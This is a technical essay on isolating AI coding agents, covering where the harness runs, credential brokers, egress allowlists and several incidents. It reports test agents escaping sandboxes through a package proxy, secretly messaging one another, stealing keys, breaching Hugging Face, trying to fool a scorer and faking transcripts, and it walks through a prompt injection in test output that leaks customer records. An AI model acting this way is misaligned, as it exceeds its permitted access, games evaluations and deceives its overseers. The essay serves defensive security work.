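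Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no fix. The Hacker News also calls the flaw "patched", but the change it describes is that newer versions of Cowork run in the cloud by default. People who chose to keep running Cowork locally were still exposed when the reports appeared.

Anthropic's position has some merit, because the flaw that gave the researchers root was in Linux, and updating the guest's kernel would fix it. But Oren Yomtov, the lead researcher at Accomplish AI quoted in both reports, argues that the same part of the kernel regularly produces similar flaws, so anyone who ships a Linux image will be "structurally one bug behind". His argument is stronger, because Anthropic chose to share the disk, which meant that every future flaw of this kind would allow an escape to the host.

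Accomplish AI recommended turning off kernel features that ordinary users in the guest don't need, which would make it harder to become root. It also suggested sharing the disk read-only, which would stop an attacker from altering files but not from reading the SSH keys. Its best proposal is to share only the folders the user has connected. Root in the guest could then read nothing else on the disk, and the promised limit on folder access would no longer depend on the guest kernel.

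Running Cowork in the cloud also removes the Mac's disk from the virtual machine, but local files that Claude opens through the desktop app then go to Anthropic's servers for processing. Claude can still use the folders and connected services the user has allowed, and Anthropic warns that isolation "doesn't limit what Claude reads or does".

Anthropic had rejected an earlier report about Cowork for a different reason. According to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026), the security company Armadin found a way to run commands as root in the Cowork for Windows sandbox and remove its network restrictions. Anthropic replied that this was not a security issue because the attacker must already be running code on the host. That is reasonable if the sandbox exists to protect the host from what runs inside it, since an attacker on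 the host can already read the user's files. The same reasoning would not apply to SharedRoot, which starts from code inside the sandbox.

### Arguments for an outside harness

OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, the documentation for a beta feature of its agent toolkit, makes the same split as Managed Agents. The harness runs in infrastructure the developer trusts and handles authentication, billing, audit logs, human review and failure recovery. The sandbox has narrow credentials and runs commands, installs packages and holds files. OpenAI calls a harness inside the sandbox "convenient for prototypes" but warns that this arrangement puts the agent's controls in the same place as the code the model runs.

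Each of these functions is more reliable outside the sandbox. A malicious package inside it can't read the developer's main keys or delete lines from the audit log. It can't lower the count of model calls, because the harness makes those calls elsewhere. It also can't answer an approval prompt or restart the harness with prompts switched off.

The sandbox may still need its own credential. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* describes a setup where a program in the sandbox uses a key to connect to OpenAI's service. It warns that generated code can read this key, so OpenAI restricts the key to connecting environments and tells developers to keep their application key outside the sandbox. Anthropic distrusts this kind of narrow permission, but here the key has only one use. A thief might still be able to connect their own machine and receive work meant for the real sandbox, so developers should revoke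 the key if they suspect a leak. For other companies' services, OpenAI recommends a credential broker, and Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a similar arrangement where the sandbox holds only a placeholder for the key.

Separating the harness from the generated code in software also doesn't guarantee that they run on separate machines. OpenAI's toolkit can use Docker, a hosted provider or a temporary workspace on the developer's own computer, and OpenAI recommends starting with the temporary workspace for local development. With that option, the harness and the generated code are on the same computer again, and the harness is only as safe as the limits on the commands that run there.

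### Arguments for an inside harness

Existing harnesses work unchanged inside the sandbox, which is the practical reason to keep them there. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI are designed to run on the same machine as the files they edit, with access to a shell. Docker's product and Prasakis's SideKernel put the whole harness in the sandbox, so developers can keep their usual tools, settings and plug-ins. Moving the harness out means replacing its direct access to files and commands with calls to another machine, which takes work and creates new ways to fail.

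There is also a security argument for running the harness inside the sandbox. A harness reads a lot of text that attackers can influence, including test output, project settings and web pages. If a bug lets an attacker use that text to take control of a harness inside the sandbox, the attacker gains little beyond what the sandbox already contains, whereas the same bug in an outside harness gives the attacker a foothold in infrastructure that was supposed to be safe. The three flaws in which Claude Code acted on project files before the user had trusted the folder show that this kind of bug does occur.

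An outside harness is also part of the trusted computing base for every guarantee that depends on it, such as asking a person before each push. Showing that a harness deserves this trust is hard because it changes with every model. For example, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished tasks too early when it was running out of context, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. Engineers added resets to the harness to prevent this, but the resets were useless with Claude Opus 4.5. Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to test completely is a poor fit for software that engineers revise this often.

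The table compares what an attacker gains in each arrangement.

| Arrangement | From hostile code in the sandbox | From a hostile harness |
|---|---|---|
| Early Managed Agents, all in one container | Credentials, the session and control of the harness | The same |
| Managed Agents now | Files in the sandbox and use of the attached repositories | Use of every tool the session permits and control of new log entries, but no stored credentials |
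| Local Cowork with the harness on the Mac | The connected folders, or all of the user's files after becoming root | Probably whatever the logged-in user can do |
| OpenAI's split | Files and narrow credentials in the sandbox | The developer's keys, approvals, billing and audit log |

Managed Agents has the best of these arrangements because it separates the harness from both the sandbox and the credentials. If an attacker replaced the harness with their own program, they could misuse the session's tools until somebody stopped them, but they couldn't steal the credentials. Another option is to move the harness out of the sandbox and confine it too, as Zero-Trust Agent Cells does with an agent's runtime.

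### What comes back from the sandbox

Everything the sandbox returns is unverified, wherever the harness runs. For example, the `execute` call returns a string, but neither a string nor an exit code proves which program produced it.

Files need the same caution. OpenAI tells developers to check generated files before using them and to review them before moving them out of the sandbox, especially if the agent could read private documents. Managed Agents automatically collects whatever the agent writes to an output folder and makes it available for download, but this only establishes that the files came from the session, not that they are safe to open or run.

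The risk from saved sandboxes is easier to overlook. In OpenAI's toolkit, a developer uses a manifest to list the starting files and settings of a fresh workspace, but a run can also resume an earlier session or start from a snapshot of its files. If a package tampered with the project in the first session, the snapshot carries the changes into the second, and the manifest doesn't show them. A developer who needs a known starting point should build a new workspace from the manifest. Managed Agents has a related problem because one harness can pass a sandbox to another, and the second has no independent record of what happened in it before.

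Repository files can also influence an outside harness from the start. Anthropic explains that when a customer attaches a repository to Managed Agents, the service loads any skills (packaged instructions for the agent) in a particular folder. Anyone who can add files to that folder can therefore instruct the agent, even though the harness runs on a different machine.

### An outside harness that follows injected text

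The most serious remaining risk is that text from the sandbox leads the harness to misuse its authority. Suppose the agent in the example job can also read customer records, and a malicious package adds an instruction to the test output to include some of them in a public bug report. The sandbox returns the output, the harness passes it to Claude, and Claude follows the instruction. The harness then sends the request to the bug tracker through the proxy, which adds a valid credential. The attack needs no sandbox escape, and the sandbox's network limits may not apply because the request comes from outside it.

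The session log would be little help in detecting this. Anthropic points out that once a poisoned result has led an agent to leak data, the log contains only a successful, authorised call. Claude Code and Cowork therefore send tool calls through proxies that can inspect the results before Claude reads them. A small, fast model can do the inspection. Anthropic accepts the added delay but admits inspection isn't a perfect defence.

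Managed Agents does apply one network rule to these outside tools. If a customer restricts the sandbox's network and the agent's configuration includes an MCP server that is not on the allowlist, the session won't start, unless the customer has turned this check off. The rule controls which services the agent can use but not what it sends to them, so the agent could still leak a record by filing it in a bug tracker the customer has approved.

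Another approach is to have a second agent read the untrusted material and return only structured facts, such as the name of the failing test and the line number. This keeps most injected instructions from reaching the main agent. It works only if the main agent trusts those facts no more than raw output, because the second agent may have followed instructions in the hostile text.

Giving the harness less authority is a more dependable protection. Read-only access to a database prevents an injected instruction from changing the data, and the instruction can't misuse a tool that the session doesn't have. To finish the example job, the harness needs to read one bug report and open a pull request in one repository. With only those permissions and no access to customer records, the worst the injected sentence could produce is a bad pull request, which a reviewer can reject.

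## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: a token that stated its own permissions

Managed Agents keeps the harness and the keys out of the sandbox, but the sandbox still depends on outside services, such as the proxy that adds a Git token to a push. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes through another such service, a package proxy, and then broke into Hugging Face. A package proxy stores copies of public packages so that sandboxes can install them without contacting public registries. OpenAI's proxy was its own installation of JFrog's Artifactory.

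The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit vulnerabilities in software. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it ran the test without the classifiers that restrict its public models, to measure the models' full ability. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some. A developer's coding agent is much less likely to behave like this, but the strictest threat model assumes that it might. The incident is the best public evidence of how well boundary services withstand such behaviour.

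### How the agents got out

The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they were allowed to reach Artifactory, which could reach the internet.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another in Artifactory, then used it to reach the internet | An internal team noticed some of this |
| 26 June | Became administrators of Artifactory through a flaw in its token checks | Staff investigated an alert the next day and advised that the test could continue |
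| 4–6 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Discovered the break-in, rebuilt Artifactory and blocked the token flaw |
| 8–9 July | Reached the internet again through other flaws in Artifactory | Had resumed its cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Ran code on Hugging Face's servers and copied private data | Did not yet know |
| 19–20 July | Took over parts of OpenAI's research systems | Investigated an alert, stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face |

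The agents got out through flaws that made Artifactory fetch addresses for them. OpenAI had already closed the token flaw by then, so it was not the route to Hugging Face.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent but did not know whose, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the attack began when Hugging Face's data-processing software opened a malicious dataset, and that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

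OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes them as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The alert of 27 June came from monitoring outside the sandboxes. The staff who investigated it correctly found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network, but nobody treated this as a reason to stop.

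### A service that fetched addresses for its callers

When a sandbox asks for a package that the package proxy has not stored, the proxy downloads it from a public registry. Artifactory had a flaw that let callers influence which address it contacted, which is known as server-side request forgery. The request leaves from the proxy, with the proxy's network access, so a firewall that blocks connections from the sandbox has no such connection to block.

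The same mistake can let callers reach places behind the proxy as well as beyond it. On 12 June, agents made Artifactory send a request to its own internal interface, which replied with its version number. The disclosure was trivial, but it shows that callers could reach the interface.

*CVE-2026-65925* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes one of these flaws. It let a user with only read access to one kind of repository make Artifactory request unintended addresses and return the responses. INCIBE's Dutch counterpart, NCSC-NL, lists at least four such flaws in Artifactory, several of them in the handling of particular package formats. One may not have required a login. A patch for one format doesn't protect the others, so a more dependable fix is to limit where the proxy can connect, whatever its callers request.

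Severity scores are a poor guide here. The fetching flaws in NCSC-NL's list score 6.5 or 6.8 out of 10, rated medium, while the token flaw scores 8.8. But if a sandbox relies on the proxy to keep it off the internet, a fetching flaw breaks that isolation immediately.

### The refresh endpoint

An access token is data that a program shows to a service to prove what it may do. Tokens often expire quickly, so a service may have a refresh endpoint, an address where a program can exchange an old token for a new one. Artifactory's access tokens contain their own permissions, called the scope, and a digital signature. Creating the signature requires a secret key, so a program without the key cannot edit the scope and produce a matching signature.

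The refresh endpoint accepted an access token that had an invalid signature and claimed an administrator's scope. It then issued a new token with that scope and a valid signature, so in effect a caller received whatever permissions it claimed. The caller had to show that it was entitled to renew a token, but the ordinary credential that OpenAI had given to many sandboxes was enough.

This was worse than an ordinary missed check because the endpoint turned a false claim into a genuine credential. Any other part of Artifactory would accept the new token even after properly checking its signature. The agents used their new rights to create administrator accounts and install plug-ins that ran their commands inside Artifactory.

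OpenAI does not give this flaw a CVE number, but its description matches CVE-2026-65616. According to JFrog's summary, reproduced in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65616* (2026), a faulty check of a refresh token's signature lets ordinary users obtain a signed administrator token. NCSC-NL also connects the batch of flaws that includes this one to OpenAI's incident, so the match is close to certain. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) directs customers who run their own installations to the fixed versions, including Artifactory 7.161.

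OpenCVE's record lists no known exploitation and puts the chance of exploitation at under 1%, but the agents had used the flaw a month before JFrog published it. Teams that use these fields to decide what to patch first would have ranked the flaw low.

Artifactory has also had the opposite fault. Versions before 7.133.11 checked a token's signature and issuer but not its scope, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42016* (2026). A service needs to check both signature and scope, because a valid signature shows that the issuer wrote the permissions but not that they cover the request.

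### Identity claims in the example job

In the example job, the code host and the package proxy must each determine who is making a request and what that caller is allowed to do. How much information they have for this depends on how they identify the caller.

A service accepts a bearer token from anyone who presents it. The agents at OpenAI found 14 Hugging Face users' tokens in a public dataset and shared them. When an agent used one, Hugging Face received a valid token for a real account, though the account's owner was not involved in the request. If the example job uses a bearer token, the token shows the code host only that some program has a copy.

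A signed token can include the permissions its issuer granted, such as pushing to one repository until six o'clock, and the code host can verify them without contacting the issuer. The code host still can't verify who holds the token, and anyone who has the signing key can make valid tokens. On 13 July, agents running code inside Artifactory stole its signing key and made themselves a valid administrator token. Six days later, agents in a separate test found key material that the earlier agents had left in a readable part of the cache, and used it to make one too. Correct signature checks would have accepted those tokens. A separate signing service would have kept the key away from the agents, although a compromised Artifactory could still have requested tokens from it.

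Alternatively, the token can be a random string that contains no permissions. The service looks up the token's scope in its own records at each request, so the caller can't gain permissions by editing the token, and an administrator can withdraw a permission at once. In the example job, the service would check what the token permits at the moment of the push. The records then need protection. Once the agents had become administrators of Artifactory, they could create accounts with any permissions, and a correct lookup would have confirmed those permissions.

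The service can also identify a caller by the channel on which its request arrives, ignoring anything the caller presents. The host might give each sandbox its own virtual network connection and label the traffic itself. The sandbox then needs no token for the package proxy, so there is none to steal and use elsewhere. The label proves that a request came from the sandbox running the example job, but it doesn't show whether the harness, the test runner or a malicious package sent it, because they all share the connection. Signing each request with a key inside the sandbox has the same limit, since a hostile process there can use the key.

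A channel identifies only the last sender, so a service that relays requests can mislead whoever receives them. Hugging Face's investigators found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory, which identified the company but none of the sandboxes behind it. The two companies eventually connected their investigations by comparing records. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and the same account appeared in its own investigation.

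For the example job, it would be sensible to take the identity from the channel and the permissions from a record outside the sandbox. The package proxy would allow this sandbox to download packages, and the code host's proxy would allow it to push one branch. Neither would read a scope from the request. At best, this identifies the sandbox but can't show that an honest program in it sent the request, so the developer has to choose permissions that would be tolerable if a malicious package used them.

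Many of OpenAI's sandboxes used the same credential, so even a correct check by Artifactory would have shown only that the caller was one of those sandboxes.

### Isolation between sandboxes

METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to study what happened. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart as well as offline, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them shared a message board on Artifactory between 8 and 13 July, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most never took part.

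The agents communicated through Artifactory's cache, without having to break into each other's sandboxes. They first noticed one another because the cache showed which packages other users had fetched. They then wrote messages as the names of folders in the cache, which required only the permissions for installing packages. As METR understands it, Artifactory's designers never set out to prevent its users from communicating. OpenAI was relying on a separation between jobs that no component guaranteed. If a security contract had included an entry for that separation, somebody would have had to ask which component enforced it.

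A shared board lets every agent use a way out that any one of them finds. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one in a thousand chance of finding one, a figure invented for illustration. There is then about a 70% chance that at least one succeeds. If the sandboxes are isolated, only the agents that find a way out can use it, which is about one on average, but if the agents can communicate, all 1,200 can use it once one of them finds it. The incident followed this pattern, with agents reusing stolen credentials and working techniques that others had passed on.

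Much of this effort went into cheating. According to OpenAI, the test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI describes the attack as a search for solutions, but METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. METR probably has better evidence about motive because it read the board and about 1,300 transcripts, though it admits it left much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

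The transcripts are also claims that need checking. METR found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had successfully faked parts by running a different command from the one shown. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both could be true, because a log can record the text of a command correctly while something in the sandbox has changed what the command does.

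### Narrow and broad repairs

OpenAI's first repair, on 5 and 6 July, was narrow. It removed the shared credential from new jobs, blocked the vulnerable token routes and restricted the requests that agents could make to Artifactory. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed that day. An agent then reached a public bug tracker through the rebuilt Artifactory just under 47 hours after it came online.

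The repair kept the token flaw closed. But on 9 July, Artifactory issued tokens valid for a year to callers who had not logged in, through another route to the same function. The agents tried to use those tokens to gain administrator rights, but failed. JFrog points out that OpenAI was running a fully patched system within two days of what JFrog calls the first security event, and presents this speed as the new standard. Fast patching helps, but it can't be the main defence against agents that find a new flaw in the same two days.

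After the link to Hugging Face became clear, OpenAI initially blocked all outbound traffic from the research sandboxes, removed Artifactory from that environment and required every job there to run in a microVM. The microVMs address a separate weakness, since agents had also gained root access on the machines running their containers. OpenAI now plans to restrict outbound traffic to approved destinations, using separate controls in the sandbox and the surrounding cluster, and to prevent services from changing their own network limits.

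Few developers can do without a package proxy, and the example job needs one. Its developer can still make three changes:

- **Block administrative routes.** The sandbox needs to download packages, so a filter in front of the proxy should allow that and refuse everything else, including requests for tokens, accounts and plug-ins. A list of permitted routes also covers the forgotten ones, which a list of known flaws doesn't.
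- **Limit the proxy's own reach.** A firewall that the proxy cannot change should let it connect only to the registries it needs. A fetching flaw then leads to a registry and no further.
- **Treat the proxy as if it were on the public internet.** JFrog's advice is to assume that agents will find and use any resource they can reach. The proxy therefore needs prompt patches, separate credentials for each sandbox and no secrets in storage that a sandbox can read.

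None of these would reliably stop agents from leaving messages in a shared cache, because an ordinary download can leave a trace visible from another sandbox. Giving each job its own cache would close that channel, but it would require more storage and repeated downloads.

### Whether ordinary network controls would have been enough

There is a good case that a firewall rule limiting Artifactory's own connections would have stopped at least the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked an agent with root access when it tried to connect directly, and the agent then turned to Artifactory. The first site it had reached through Artifactory after the rebuild was a bug tracker, which no package proxy needs, so any limits on Artifactory's connections were far too loose. OpenAI could have written a stricter rule without knowing Artifactory's flaws or judging the model's intentions.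 Such a rule is also simple enough to test thoroughly, unlike a package proxy that accepts plug-ins.

A rule of this kind can fail if it permits a site that runs its users' programs, because agents may then reach any site those programs can. In an unrelated job on 26 May, agents had web access through a second OpenAI service, WebCache, which was supposed to enforce central controls on browsing. They used publicly exposed tokens to set up a small relay program on Hugging Face, which lets users host applications, and sent a Google search through it. Registries accept uploads as well, and the agents used leaked credentials to store data and attack files in an account on an outside registry.

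Name lookups need a limit too. DNS, the system that translates host names into addresses, forwards each query to a server that the name's owner controls, so a sandbox that cannot connect to an attacker's machine may still be able to send the attacker data in the names it looks up. For the example job, the package proxy can do all the lookups, so the sandbox needs no access to public DNS.

Firewalls would have done less to stop what happened inside OpenAI, because neither the message board nor the token flaw needed an internet connection. On 19 July, agents exploited a publicly known Linux kernel flaw to break out of an Artifactory container and move through the research systems. OpenAI concludes that no single control is fully robust and that each goal needs several independent ones. Two controls are independent only if the same compromise can't disable both. If Artifactory's administrator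 could change a firewall's settings, agents that took over Artifactory could have disabled the firewall too.

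## Docker Sandboxes and model gateways: credentials, destinations and usage

OpenAI's agents could copy tokens and pass them around because the tokens were inside their sandboxes. A credential broker prevents this. It runs outside the sandbox and adds the real key to approved requests on their way out, so programs inside can use the key without holding it. Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents on a developer's own computer, has such a broker. In 2026, researchers found several flaws in the product's controls outside the sandbox that did not depend on breaking its virtual machines, so it is a good example of how a broker can fail even when the virtual machines hold.

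A model gateway outside the sandbox forwards the agent's calls to a model, so it can also count and limit them. Without a gateway, a developer who wants to know a job's cost while it runs has to trust the harness's figures.

### How the broker adds a key

Docker runs each agent in a microVM and gives it full control there, including administrator rights. The harness runs in the microVM too, which is close to the strictest threat model. A proxy on the host carries the sandbox's outbound TCP connections and blocks those to destinations that the network policy does not allow.

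An agent comes in a kit, a package that contains its set-up commands and lists the network access and credentials it needs. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains how a key reaches a service such as Anthropic's:

1. The developer stores the key on the host, normally in the operating system's keychain. On a Linux machine without a keychain, Docker puts it in a file that only file permissions protect.
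2. The developer starts a kit. If a third party made it, Docker asks the developer to approve its use of each credential and the domains that may receive the credential. Docker records this approval, called a binding, in a file on the host.
3. Inside the sandbox, the harness finds a placeholder such as `proxy-managed` where it expects a key. It sends its request with the placeholder.
4. The proxy checks whether the request matches a service that the kit declares. If it does, the proxy looks up the real key and overwrites the request's authentication header with it.
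5. The service receives a request with a valid key, and its reply goes back into the sandbox.

A malicious package can search the whole virtual machine and find only the placeholder credential. Keeping the real credential inside the sandbox is much weaker against an attacker with administrator rights. In April 2026, the sandbox provider Daytona told customers to replace API keys that had been exposed in sandboxes where the agent had administrator rights (Daytona, 2026).

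Overwriting the header can also stop a hostile program from using an attacker's key to send the developer's files to the attacker's account with the same provider. If the service accepts keys only in that header, the proxy replaces the attacker's key with the developer's, so the files go to the developer's account.

Like Docker, LangChain supports credential brokering. Its *Sandbox auth proxy* describes a proxy outside the sandbox that adds authentication headers to matching requests and controls which destinations the sandbox can reach.

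### Keys that take another route

The broker protects only the keys that pass through it, and Docker Sandboxes has let real credentials bypass it in at least two ways. Docker's release notes (2026) show that until version 0.37.1, in July 2026, logging in to a sandbox over SSH copied environment variables such as `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` from the developer's computer into the sandbox by default. The next version stopped sessions from Claude's desktop app from exposing their access tokens inside the sandbox.

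A kit that uses OAuth, a sign-in method in which the service issues a token after the user logs in, can also use the passthrough setting to send the real token into the sandbox. A security contract for this product should therefore guarantee only that keys managed by the proxy stay outside the sandbox, and developers should check which keys those are.

Docker has narrowed another exception, which lets developers create a custom secret with its own placeholder for services that don't fit the usual arrangement. In an earlier version of Docker's documentation, the proxy replaced the placeholder anywhere in a request to an approved host. The later version limits replacement to the headers. This is safer because services often store the body of a request and display it again. If the proxy puts a real key into a comment, for example, a program in the sandbox may be able to read it back from the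 website.

### A kit update that redirected the key

According to Docker's documentation, Docker asks for approval again if a kit requests domains that the binding doesn't cover. From version 0.43.0 until the fix in 0.55.0, it did not reliably do so. Docker recorded the approved domains but did not check them again on later runs, according to SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026). It checked only whether the developer had approved the service, according to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*.

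Suppose the developer in the example job approves a third-party kit that uses a key with Anthropic's service. An attacker who has taken over the publisher's account then releases an update that changes the destination to another server. On the next run, the proxy would have sent the real key to that server without prompting the developer again.

Peyton Kennedy of the application-security company Endor Labs found this flaw, CVE-2026-136998. PCQuest reports that it affected 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub, because they shared the same code. The demonstration used a test Anthropic key, and the published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation.

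The attack did not require escaping the microVM or bringing the key inside it. Docker's mistake was to treat the kit, which is configuration supplied with the agent, as policy on where the key could go. A kit lists both the domains that should receive a key and the domains the sandbox needs to contact. The binding was supposed to hold the developer's own decision about the key, but the broker ignored the destinations in it.

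The substitution test applies to a kit as well as a harness. If an attacker replaces the kit, the destinations it lists are only requests, and something outside the kit has to check them against what the developer approved. This check has to happen every time the proxy adds a key, because the kit can change between runs.

Checking the kit's origin would have helped less. By default, Docker accepts kits only from Docker Hub, its public registry, and it supports signed kits. But an attacker who controls a publisher's account can upload to the same registry and may be able to sign the update too. Keeping to one reviewed version of the kit would have protected better, since this attack depends on the kit changing after approval.

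Docker Sandboxes 0.55.0, released on 30 November 2026, makes the proxy follow separate lists of approved destinations for API keys and OAuth. It treats a binding without approved destinations as missing. Docker made a similar correction four weeks earlier in version 0.51.0, after which custom secrets without destination hosts stopped working. A broker should not send a key anywhere if its destination list is empty, because otherwise forgetting to fill in the list would allow the key to go to any destination.

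#### Evidence of a stolen key

Docker's policy log was outside the sandbox, where a malicious package could not edit it, yet it was little help with this flaw. It recorded that the policy had allowed a connection but not that the proxy had added a key, so the entry would have looked ordinary to an administrator. The broker needs to record which credential it added to which request and where it sent that request, without recording the credential itself, so that an administrator can determine whether a key has leaked.

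SC Media advises users to upgrade, review their earlier approvals and replace their keys if they detect suspicious activity. Anyone who ran an updated third-party kit on an affected version has good reason to replace their keys before seeing any such activity, because a thief may not use stolen keys right away.

Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports that Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University put decoy keys in 300 software images on public registries to measure what happens to leaked keys. In the first round, the median time before someone used an Amazon cloud key was 51 seconds. The OpenAI keys were used in small bursts, followed by several quiet weeks. About a month after the last upload, one of them received 143 requests in under 24 hours, which consumed over 18 million input tokens and emptied the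 account. These keys leaked through public images rather than a kit, but the same delay would mislead a developer who checked the account for a week and saw nothing odd.

#### Policy files in the project

Even with the fix, developers can give an agent influence over its own limits by storing those limits in the project. Guidance from the University of Cambridge recommends starting with a restrictive network profile and widening it for each project with a kit file stored beside the code. Docker has an experimental file with a similar purpose that can set a sandbox's kits, secrets, ports and resource limits. Docker encourages developers to commit this file to the project.

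Both practices make the limits easy to review and repeat. But in Docker's direct mode the agent edits the developer's working folder, so it may be able to change a file that governs the next run. A reviewer should treat a new domain in that file as a request for more access, and the host should start the sandbox from a copy the agent cannot edit.

### An allowlist that covered only web traffic

Before version 0.33.0, Docker's network policy had a flaw, CVE-2026-12039, that a hostile program could exploit without a kit. OSV's *Docker Sandboxes network egress allowlist bypass via unfiltered DNS resolution* (2026) contains Docker's description of it. The allowlist applied to web traffic but not to DNS lookups. The sandbox's DNS server passed any name to the host's resolver without checking the policy, so the program could leak data through the names it looked up.

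The broker limited the damage because a program could not leak a key that was never in the virtual machine. The program could still leak source code, customer data in test files and anything else it could read. Credential brokering and egress control protect different assets, so neither makes up for a failure of the other.

According to the entry, Docker's threat model treats the workload in the sandbox as untrusted. The flaw is therefore a clear failure of the policy, which was supposed to stop a hostile program from sending data past the allowlist.

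Docker also blocked ICMP, the protocol used by the ping command, but Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50676 · Docker · Docker Sandboxes* (2026) describes a flaw in that block too. Docker applied the block when it created a sandbox's network, but not when it rebuilt the network after a restart. A sandbox that survived the restart could then send data out over ICMP, regardless of its allowlist.

All three flaws broke Anderson's rule that the check must always be invoked. The broker checked the destination at approval but not at use, the allowlist did not apply to name lookups, and the ICMP block disappeared after a restart. A test suite that only tried forbidden websites from a new sandbox would have missed all of them. Better tests would change the kit after approval, restart the service and try every protocol the sandbox can use.

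#### A proxy that misread its input

From October 2025 to April 2026, Claude Code's network proxy had a different kind of flaw, which let hostile input bypass its list of permitted destinations. The proxy ran outside the sandbox and did check destinations, but it parsed the sandbox's input incorrectly.

Any proxy of this kind checks whether a requested name is on the list and then connects to the destination, often using different software for each step. If the two pieces of software interpret a malformed name differently, the proxy can approve one destination and connect to another. The remedy is to reject malformed names, interpret each name once and use that result for both the check and the connection.

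Finer rules create more room for such disagreements. Docker's policies can also match the path in a URL, and since version 0.53.0 they ignore case when doing so. Changing a letter's case no longer gets around a rule that blocks a path. But a rule that permits a path can now allow more than intended, if the website treats the two spellings as different pages. Docker therefore tells users to review rules that depend on case.

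Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small enough to test completely is hard to meet here, because a proxy that decrypts web requests, interprets them and rewrites their headers handles a lot of hostile input. The proxy is probably still easier to test than a harness, but running it outside the sandbox protects it from tampering, not from its own bugs.

### What a correct broker cannot stop

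A broker that sends every key only to approved destinations still can't check whether a request serves the developer. As with Managed Agents, a malicious package can push code with a token that it cannot read. If the token's permissions allow it, the package could also publish private code in the developer's account, and it could use the Anthropic key to run its own prompts at the developer's expense.

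SSH keys have the same limit. Docker can forward the host's SSH agent, a program that holds private keys and signs with them on request. Programs in the sandbox cannot copy the keys, but they can request signatures while the sandbox runs and so log in wherever the keys and the network policy allow.

An attacker can also use a permitted service without the developer's account. Docker warns that its default allowlist includes broad entries such as `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many services besides Google's AI models. If one of those services accepts uploads to an attacker's account, data can leave through an approved destination. *NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks* (Underhill, 2026) covers research by the security company Lasso that describes similar thefts through trusted tools and approved connections in NVIDIA's sandbox for agents.

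The developer can reduce the harm from such misuse. Docker makes stored service keys available to all of a user's sandboxes by default, but the developer can assign a key to just one sandbox. The developer can also remove allowlist entries that the job doesn't need. Restricting a key's permissions can also deter thieves. In the Stony Brook study, no one used the restricted keys to consume tokens.

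URL rules can narrow access further, for example by permitting only requests that concern one repository. They work poorly with services that accept many operations at a single URL, because the request body then specifies the operation.

### Token counts from the harness and the gateway

A job's bill is also only a claim if the harness supplies the usage figures. Model providers measure usage in tokens, which here means short pieces of text, not access tokens. Harnesses often keep their own counts. Claude Code, for example, can export token counts and estimated costs as telemetry, the measurements a program sends out about its own operation. These figures help developers identify expensive tasks, but a hostile harness can report false numbers.

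The provider counts tokens too and normally includes the count in its reply. A gateway outside the sandbox can read that count before the reply reaches the harness and store it where the sandbox cannot change it.

Suppose the harness reports 180,000 tokens for a job and the gateway records 2.4 million. At a flat $5 per million tokens, the job costs $0.90 by the harness's count and $12.00 by the gateway's. Real prices usually differ between input, output and text the provider has cached, so a real gateway has to record each separately.

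The $11.10 difference does not prove that anyone cheated. A harness usually resends the conversation so far with each call, and the provider counts it every time. Forty calls averaging 60,000 tokens total 2.4 million, but a harness that counted each message only once could report 180,000 through its counting method alone. The harness might also have left out calls made by helper agents, or a malicious package might have made its own calls. The developer owes $12.00 in every case and can be billed before the cause is known.

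The gateway's usage count is complete only if every request made with the key passes through the gateway. If the developer also uses the same key from a laptop, the provider's invoice will be higher than the gateway's total. Giving the gateway its own provider key makes the two figures comparable, so the gateway's count can be checked against the invoice.

Docker's proxy is well placed to count model usage, but its audit records aren't designed for that. Since version 0.37.0, they have recorded whether each allowed connection succeeded, its delay and the type of any error. One connection can carry many model calls, and one call can use a hundred tokens or a hundred thousand, so the number of connections is a poor measure of cost.

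The host can measure running time and memory in a similar way. To the host, a microVM is an ordinary program, and the host's kernel records the processor time and memory it uses. An attacker with administrator rights in the sandbox can change the sandbox's clock and falsify its statistics without affecting those records.

| Quantity | Figure from inside | Figure from outside | What the outside figure leaves open |
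|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The harness's telemetry | The provider's count, read at the gateway | Whether the calls served the job |
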